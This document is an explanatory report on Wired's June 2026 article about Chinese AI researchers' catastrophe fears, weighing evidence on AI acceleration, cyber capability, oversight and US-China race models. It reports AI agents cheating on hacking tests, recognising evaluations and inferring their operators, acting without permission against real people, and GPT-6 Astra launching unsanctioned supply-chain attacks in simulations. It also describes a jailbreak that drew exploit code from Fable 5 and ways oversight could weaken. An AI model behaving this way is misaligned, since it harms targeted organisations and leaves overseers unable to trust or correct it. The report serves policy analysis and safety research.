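# Chinese AI researchers' fears of catastrophe in Wired's June 2026 report, and how they compare with American ones

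## What did Wired report, and how much of it can be checked?

In June 2026 the American technology magazine Wired published "I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too", an article about how leading AI researchers in China see the dangers of their field. Its main claim is that researchers in China and the United States both fear that the two countries will both lose if they build AI too fast.

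Most of the companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are in China and the United States. Several of them openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Both governments treat the technology as a matter of national power. Despite this rivalry, some researchers in both countries share the fear that Wired described. It concerns catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, the failure of vital systems or a lasting loss of human control. Loss of control here means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

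### Two second-hand accounts

Everything that follows about the article's contents is second-hand, drawn from two publications that reported particular statements from it. The earlier is a short Semafor newsletter item of 25 June, *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026), so Wired's article appeared no later than that date. Most of the item is business news. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, hopes to at least double the size of all its departments in pursuit of AGI, and its rival Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, plans to spend the proceeds of a domestic stock-market listing on the same goal. Semafor also reported that experts had told Wired that competition without cooperation carries cybersecurity risks that could be catastrophic for both superpowers. It quoted a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whom it did not name, as saying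 that "AI doesn't need a Chernobyl moment". A Chernobyl moment is a single AI disaster grave enough to change how the world treats the technology.

Semafor's summary is the best support outside Wired for the article's main claim, but it is narrower. The summary is about cybersecurity, while the claim covers AI development as a whole, and Semafor attributes the danger more to a lack of cooperation than to speed. Semafor also didn't give the experts' nationalities, and the one person it quoted works at an American university, so the summary alone doesn't show whether any Chinese researcher voiced the fear.

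The account of Chinese researchers' fears comes from *The Chernobyl Moment for Artificial Intelligence*, a Substack newsletter post by Charlie Angus, a former member of the Canadian parliament. Angus gives no date but places Wired's article in the previous month, so the post is probably from July. According to Angus, Wired reported that Chinese researchers are increasingly concerned about a "Chernobyl" moment in the race to create superhuman intelligence. He also quoted "one Chinese researcher", who compared the situation to "driving faster and faster while the road gets narrower and the fog gets thicker".

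That is the full attribution. The line follows Angus's own description of an arms race between China, the United States and private companies, so the researcher probably meant that race. But because Angus supplied the context, the researcher may have meant something narrower, such as the pace of work inside one laboratory.

Angus writes as a campaigner, and his post is loose with some details that can be checked against other sources. He described the US government's June order on two models made by Anthropic, the American company behind Claude, as President Trump cutting off foreign countries' access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) shows that the order covered foreign nationals wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, and that the company disabled the models for every customer. Angus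 also called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the "owner" of the Claude program. These are errors in paraphrase, and a striking direct quotation is harder to garble, so the driving image is probably close to what Wired printed. Angus's summary of what Chinese researchers in general believe deserves less weight. Semafor attributes the Chernobyl remark to the MIT scientist, while Angus attributes the same fear to researchers in China, and neither quotes a Chinese researcher using the word "Chernobyl".

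Neither account identifies the researcher who spoke of the narrowing road, the question that prompted the remark, or the language in which it was made, and neither gives the number of people Wired interviewed. If the speaker heads a company that trains frontier models, the remark is testimony from someone taking part in the race, and it reveals much more about the mood of the field than it would coming from an academic who has studied AI safety for years and was presumably worried already. The number of interviews also affects how much the article shows about the field, since the headline's "top AI experts" could be four people or forty.

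### The conference in Beijing

Neither account gives the location of the interviews. The most likely occasion is the yearly conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute, which opened on 12 June and brought together a large part of the Chinese field. Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026), a report on the website of the state-run newspaper Global Times, put attendance at more than 10,000 over two days. The participants included more than 40 founders and chief executives of AI companies, and speakers came from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and China's leading universities.

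World models and AI agents dominated the programme, according to Huanqiu. World models are AI systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves, for example that a glass pushed off a table will break. AI agents carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision. The organisers gave agents three forums, up from one the year before. At the opening, BAAI presented Physis-v0.1, which it describes as the first general world model, according to China's international state broadcaster, CGTN (2026).

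BAAI also launched four agents of its own. Zheng (2026), in *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期*, a report for the China Securities Journal, described one that reads heart MRI scans, which BAAI developed with Anzhen Hospital in Beijing. Another, AREX, helps scientists search the literature, design experiments and write papers. Such work is far from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. But a BAAI press release that Barchart (2026) carried lists recursive self-improvement among the topics of a roundtable of prominent model-builders.

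The foreign guests included two winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), spoke about combining that method with knowledge of the brain's reward systems, CGTN reported. Whitfield Diffie, a founder of modern cryptography, came to discuss security and trust in a world of AI agents, according to BAAI. Huanqiu reported that more than 20 leading international institutions were represented, including Meta, Nvidia, Harvard and MIT. MIT's presence is consistent with the remark Semafor quoted, but it is weak evidence, because an MIT scientist can talk to Wired without travelling to Beijing.

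Little in this coverage suggests that anyone was freaking out. CGTN mentioned AI safety last in a list of topics. Zheng wrote about falling costs and new uses for agents. Huanqiu gave most of its space to world models and neuroscience, and mentioned the risks of AI only in its final lines, in a summary of a speech by BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun. These outlets are independent of BAAI, but all belong to or answer to the Chinese state, and they were covering a state-backed institute's showcase. The scarcity of alarm in their coverage is therefore weak evidence about what researchers would tell a foreign reporter in conversation.

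### Chips, open models and the June access order

Much of the history of the rivalry behind the article concerns chips. Training and running a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised processors, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. In 2021 a US commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that China's progress in AI should concern all Americans and called for tighter limits on the sale of chipmaking equipment. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, traces that warning's influence on what followed. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls that forbid the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China without a government licence.

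Strict controls were still in force in July 2026, when President Xi Jinping opened Shanghai's annual World AI Conference (WAIC). Ma, Feng and Liu (2026) noted in *WATCH LIVE*, their South China Morning Post coverage of the speech, that Beijing had responded to the controls by speeding up its drive for self-reliance. That month, Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported that three more bills on chip exports to China were set to be added to the Senate's annual defence bill.

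Some export-controlled chips still reach China. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese-language technology news, summarises a June report that large Chinese companies were increasingly buying Nvidia's controlled B300 processors directly rather than through intermediaries, as they had before. The US government has also at times held back from tightening restrictions. According to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, it reportedly decided in June, to avoid raising tensions with China, not to add DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply.

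Chinese developers have stayed close behind the American leaders. DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 and said it was three to six months behind the best models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. In June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which the company places at the frontier. Semafor said more cautiously that it had closed the gap with top US models. That month, Z.ai's cofounder Jie Tang predicted that China would have a model on a par with Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* judged that Kimi K3, a later Chinese release, was already getting close.

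GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. Chinese companies have built much of their following abroad by releasing such models. Low prices also help. Transformer relayed a report that Microsoft was considering DeepSeek V4 as a cheaper model for one of its office products. A company can switch off a model that it keeps on its own servers, but once others have downloaded a model's parameters, neither the developer nor the government can recall those copies. Users with the skill to retrain the model can also remove its safeguards.

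The US government used that possibility in June. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for general use and had heavy safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. It couldn't reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it disabled both models for everyone. In Beijing it was early morning on 13 June, the second and last day of the BAAI conference.

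The trigger was a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. According to Transformer's reconstruction, which rests largely on press reports, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter on a call with administration officials, who then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models. When Anthropic seemed to push back, Trump approved the export controls.

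Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that the flaws were minor, that other public models could find them too, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had a commercial interest in objecting, but a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos, formerly Meta's chief security officer, also urged the administration to restore access, arguing that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers.

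In Anthropic's later tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that, according to Amazon's report, Fable 5 had found, and it produced the same demonstration of an attack. So for this one technique, Chinese users could get from a domestic model whatever the order withheld. Mythos 5 is different because Anthropic rates it above every other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. An unrestricted rival to it is the kind of danger that the experts in Semafor's summary may have had in mind.

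The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order an escalation in the use of export controls to keep foreign nationals from frontier models. At that month's summit of the G7 group of wealthy democracies, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed the American recognition of AI's dangers but criticised the decision as in some respects "strictly nationalist". India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, insisted that democratic nations must have access. The order was still in force when Semafor's item appeared on 25 June. The government lifted it on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and both models returned the next day. DW, the German international broadcaster, reported the reversal and said that OpenAI had also received a request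 to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

By October China had its own export controls on AI. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, concluded in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that the controls would not end the release of open-weight models.

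## Is AI moving faster while the margin for error shrinks and visibility falls?

The Chinese researcher whom Angus quoted did not explain the image of the narrowing road. The interpretation used here is that it makes three testable claims: AI is improving at a rising rate, the same mistake does more damage than it once did, and people see less of what AI systems can do and why. The researcher may have meant something looser. Much of the useful evidence appeared after Wired's article, so it can help us judge whether the researcher was right but is little help in judging what the researcher knew in June.

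### Speed

The most direct measurement of pace comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team's size at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

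METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding covers well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear test of success. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

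METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, which would be an early form of recursive self-improvement. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

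Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that evidence had been redacted. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider who saw all of it might still be unsure.

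The published figures are consistent with a much smaller effect. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look steeper than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. Mowshowitz finds the overall result convincing but concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

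Other measurements also show acceleration. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can finish alone, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025 it had estimated eight months. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Epoch's and METR's results overlap somewhat, since METR used a version of Epoch's index and Epoch used one of METR's measures. Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, within METR's baseline period, so the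 doubling at Anthropic is in addition to the speed-up they brought.

METR's study covers one American company. The public evidence on Chinese developers is mostly the models they release and outside tests of them. In November 2025 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. DeepSeek V4 followed in April 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 16 July. The news site Axios wrote that K3 had "erased America's AI lead". Transformer disputed this, noting that Moonshot itself did not place the model at the frontier.

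A week after the release, the British and American institutes published a joint test of K3's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which supports Transformer's view. It included a simulated attack called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps on a company network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models completed it in six and seven. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in browser software, K3 never produced an attack that took full control, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. ChinaTalk's judgement that K3 was already getting close to Mythos therefore looks too generous on hacking.

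The Chinese models are nevertheless following quickly. K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of the month before. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones only that spring. In a comparison that left out K3, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months before them, whereas the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this narrowing doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the larger jumps that American models made in the spring.

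Transformer says Moonshot probably relied in part on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, China's pace depends partly on America's, and slower progress at the American frontier would slow both countries.

### The narrowing road

In AI development, the driver's small swerve corresponds to an ordinary error, such as a safeguard that lets a harmful request through or an agent with access it should not have. The damage depends on what the model can do. If an engineer accidentally leaves a test agent connected to the internet, a weak agent will probably achieve nothing, but one that can break into well-defended networks may break into one. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had acted without permission against real people and organisations. Greater care may not make up for the greater damage. If a developer halves the chance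 of an error while the damage from each error grows tenfold, the expected damage still rises fivefold.

AISI's test of two OpenAI models, published on 1 December 2026, shows how fast AI's capacity for damage has grown. AISI spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The Last Ones had been small and weakly defended, and its builders had deliberately included an attack path. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted attack path, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

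Without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra reached the test's goal, administrative control of the company's research systems, in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. One run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

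*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond. It was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. The result shows that these models can break into a hardened network that nobody is actively defending, but not whether they could get past an alert security team at a bank or a power company. However, AISI noted that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' performance.

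A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Because this was a simulation, the mistake only made the result somewhat less precise. But it happened even though specialists had spent five months on the network's security, which suggests that such errors will keep occurring however careful people are.

AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model earns that rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second criterion. For the first, the security lab Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*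 reports success on 39 per cent of hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class, "Elite", so the most difficult targets still seem out of reach.

The strongest argument against the claim that the margin for error is shrinking is that defences are improving too. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time. OpenAI has therefore also extended its monitoring of high-risk users. In July the Trump administration launched Gold Eagle, which Transformer described as a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws across government and critical infrastructure.

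Refusals protect people only while the developer controls the model. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American test, and TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released the model's parameters. AISI calls the danger from open-weight models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. K3 itself is a limited threat. It can take over small, weakly defended networks when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

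The worry is about its successors. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so if the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model of similar hacking ability would appear between March and June 2027. That estimate is rough, given AISI's caution about the recent jumps, and Beijing could prevent the release. In July, Transformer expected Chinese models to reach a dangerous level within about six months and Chinese companies to stop releasing the parameters of their best models for that reason. Organisations may have less than a year to harden their networks.

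### The fog

Developers train a frontier model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they must then try to find out how it behaves. They mostly do this by testing it, reading the text it produces as it reasons, and examining its internal activity. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that AISI published in May 2026, drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities to assess how long these methods will last. According to AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the methods largely work on today's systems. But they depend on features of current models that may disappear, and the report identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken.

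Frontier models are already getting better at recognising when they are being tested and adjusting their behaviour. In many safety tests, researchers give a model a chance to deceive or break a rule and count how often it does. If the model recognises the test, a good score may show only how it behaves when watched. The experts AISI interviewed disagree about whether such tests still provide meaningful evidence.

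An experiment that AISI described in April suggests how hard it is to disguise a test from an AI agent. Its staff put an agent in a sealed-off environment on the institute's research platform and took some precautions to avoid revealing who they were. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the research there. The experiment doesn't show that an agent would behave differently after learning these things. In July AISI also reported finding cheating in every one of its tests of hacking ability, so a high score may partly reflect shortcuts rather than hacking skill.

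Some evidence about deliberate underperformance, in which a model hides its abilities, is reassuring. AISI reported in December 2025 that some models could do this when told to but that none had done so intentionally in its test runs, according to a summary by techUK, a British trade association. AISI also warned that methods for detecting underperformance may work less well on more capable models, and all the models in this year's tests are newer than its report.

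Reading a model's reasoning is one of the strongest ways to oversee it, because a model that plans something harmful often has to work out the plan in text. Some researchers expect new designs that reason entirely in internal numbers, which would make this method impossible. Others doubt that such designs will replace current ones. If they do, overseers will depend more on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

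Interpretability may not be able to make up for the loss of visibility. Developers already probe models' internal activity, but this works partly because people can still make sense of the patterns they find. AISI warns that this may stop being true as systems develop. It also thinks newer oversight methods are not yet mature enough to compensate for the weakening of current ones.

Secrecy can keep outsiders from learning what a developer knows. In August Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version read by METR was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated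 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. Readers of the public version had little chance of noticing how uncertain this was.

Visibility is even poorer between countries. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the British and American institutes could run only some of their tests before its parameters came out, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark. Publishing the parameters lets any government test the model itself, but it reveals nothing about stronger models that a company keeps in-house. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that acceleration shows most clearly in those models. None of the five companies with which METR lists having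 piloted assessments of frontier risk (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon) is Chinese.

Outsiders, however, now see more of some companies than ever before. METR described the access Anthropic gave it for the autumn study as unprecedented. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff and had ten working days to run its own tests with the model's reasoning visible. METR has also attacked the internal systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their agents, to find weak points. This access does not seem to have made METR uncritical. In May it publicly judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

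These arrangements depend on the companies' consent. Anthropic supplied most of the evidence for the Mythos 5.1 assessment and could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. In September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Because the test revealed a worrying tendency, it counts against the claim that visibility is falling, but it is hardly reassuring.

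### Which part of the image has the best support?

The claim that AI is moving faster holds up. Even METR's lowest figure is above the old rate, and AISI found acceleration with different tests in a different field. The direction of the change is much more certain than its size. The margin for error depends on both how much damage models can do and how hard their targets are to attack. AISI has shown that models can do far more damage than they could in the spring, but nobody has measured on the same scale how much harder the targets have become to attack. The claim that visibility is falling is the weakest of the three as a description of the present, because monitoring mostly works and outside testing has grown. It is more convincing as a forecast, since many of the experts who study oversight expect current methods to become less effective.

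Faster progress may also reduce visibility. AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy test, and two models then solved it in every completed run the first time the institute tested them. A test that a model always passes can't measure the limits of its abilities, so AISI will need a harder one. If models keep improving at the recent pace, they may be able to pass that test too before it is finished.

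## How could a race make a disaster more likely?

In the Chinese researcher's image, a driver who can't see the road speeds up instead of slowing down. Competition is one explanation, since each developer may prefer a slower pace but expect to lose if it slows down alone. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned that explanation into a short mathematical model that many later models build on. All three worked with the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which studied threats to human survival.

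### Safety traded for speed

Each team in the model has a capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's speed is its capability minus its safety level. The fastest team builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. If that team's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster, which would ruin every team.

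In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, a leader and a follower, and each knows the other's capability. The lead is the difference between the two capabilities. The leader wants to be as safe as it can, but every precaution makes it easier to overtake. To win, the follower must set its own safety below the leader's by slightly more than the lead. It therefore compares two payoffs:

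- letting the leader win: leader's safety × (1 − enmity)
- overtaking: slightly less than leader's safety − lead

Overtaking doesn't pay as long as leader's safety × enmity is no greater than the lead. The highest safety level that the leader can afford is therefore

safety = min(1, lead ÷ enmity)

where the cap reflects the fact that nothing is safer than completely safe.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without being overtaken, which makes the risk of disaster 60 per cent. If it chose 0.6, the follower could overtake with a safety level just under 0.4, and would do so because its payoff would be almost 0.4, against 0.3 for letting the leader win. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's limit falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent. The teams' skills are the same, but the follower minds losing more, so it would accept a greater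 risk of disaster to win.

| Risk of disaster | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Lead 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Lead 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's matters in this derivation. If American companies are ahead, the important question is how much Chinese developers and their government would mind coming second.

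Enmity is the loss from coming second divided by the loss from a disaster, both measured against winning, so it depends on more than hostility. A government that thinks a disaster would be twice as bad as losing has an enmity of 0.5. If it comes to think a disaster would be five times as bad, its enmity falls to 0.2, even if it is just as hostile to its rival. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can then choose complete safety. The fears Wired reported could therefore make a disaster less likely, if the people who set the follower's pace share them.

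The model's oddest result is that more information can raise the risk. When enmity is 1 and each team's capability is set at random between 0 and 1, two teams that know all the capabilities face an average risk of 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if neither team knows even its own. The risk is higher because a team that knows it is just behind also knows exactly how much caution to drop. Adding competitors raises the risk in both cases, to 83 and 80 per cent with five teams.

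This probably doesn't carry over to real AI development, which lasts for years and gives rivals time to respond. Taken literally, it would make secrecy between rivals a protection. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment and find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival reacts.

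### The case for cooperation

In the formula, if the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, either halving enmity or doubling the lead raises the safety level the leader can maintain from 0.4 to 0.8. This supports two policies that are hard to combine: cooperating with China to reduce enmity, and holding China back to increase the lead, which is one purpose of US export controls.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. This approach helps whichever country is ahead. Cooperation can also provide far more time than a lead can. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) simulates a leader six months ahead of a follower that initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader pauses, the follower has fewer of those ideas left to use as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch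 up. The simulated risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent in a full-speed race, 29 per cent if the leader uses those 12 months for safety research, and 2.3 per cent if both countries pause for 36 months.

Gan took the main inputs for these percentages from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which unrestrained development carries a 75 per cent risk. The percentages are not forecasts. Only the comparisons between policies are informative, and they also depend on his assumptions.

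States can have selfish reasons to cooperate. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and ask when a selfish state would pause work on superintelligence. If it regards losing control as bad enough, it pauses regardless of what its rival does. If both states fear this somewhat less, they prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each worries about being the only one to stop, so the outcome depends on trust. Two of the authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though readers can check the mathematics.

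Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that developers race when the shared danger is low but not when it is high. The 2025 paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes instead that developers race however large the catastrophe would be. It describes developers to whom coming second seems infinitely bad, which amounts to an enmity far above 1. Fear of disaster therefore restrains developers only if losing the race seems bearable by comparison.

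That is a problem for any deal that keeps the countries in their current order. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A country might also cheat, and because computing power would keep growing during a joint pause, one that secretly resumed work would advance faster the later it started. In Gan's main example, this makes a voluntary agreement unsustainable after about 19 months, or about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much.

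### The case for keeping a US lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a lead in a 2024 essay. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could use part of its lead to make AI safe, then use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime. In the 2013 model, too, the leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger. Aschenbrenner also feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship's rule permanent. For someone who holds that view, enmity is high for good reason, and diplomacy should not lower it.

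Anthropic takes a similar position. In July 2026 it urged tighter export controls, saying that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a set of such measures could widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years, when he expects AI to matter most geopolitically. The source for his remarks is *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a hostile article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Anthropic's argument could be right even though the company would profit from weaker Chinese competition.

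Gan's simulations give it some support, because slowing down at home can backfire while a rival keeps going. One rule he tests slows the leader whenever the monthly danger gets too high. If the follower is ignored, the rule cuts the risk from 75 to 65 per cent. If the follower keeps racing, the rule raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent, because the follower catches up just when both countries' systems are most dangerous. Roussel and colleagues also find that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are nearly level.

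Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, made a more modest version of the case, limited to the most dangerous abilities, in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026). He thinks the United States should keep a lead in narrow areas such as hacking, because it would be bad if China got a model like Anthropic's Mythos first and tried it out on American defences.

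A lead reduces the risk of disaster mainly when the leader uses it to pause for longer. When Gan halves the rate at which the leader's ideas reach the follower, the risk falls from 29 to 18 per cent, but about 7 of those 11 points come from the leader's longer pause. When he halves the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for limits on chips, the risk falls by only 5 points, and nearly 4 of them come from the longer pause. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current US government would use a lead this way, since it seeks dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

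American companies also race one another. In the 2013 model, how cautious the leader can be depends on its lead over its nearest rival. If OpenAI is a few weeks behind Anthropic, a longer lead over China doesn't let Anthropic be more cautious unless a rule or an agreement also restrains OpenAI.

Export controls may also increase enmity. If they raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the safety level the leader can maintain stays at 0.4, so the controls don't improve safety. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called Amodei's remarks "hostile" in the Global Times article. One commentator in a state newspaper is a poor measure of national feeling, but nobody has a better one, so the net effect of the controls on safety is unknown.

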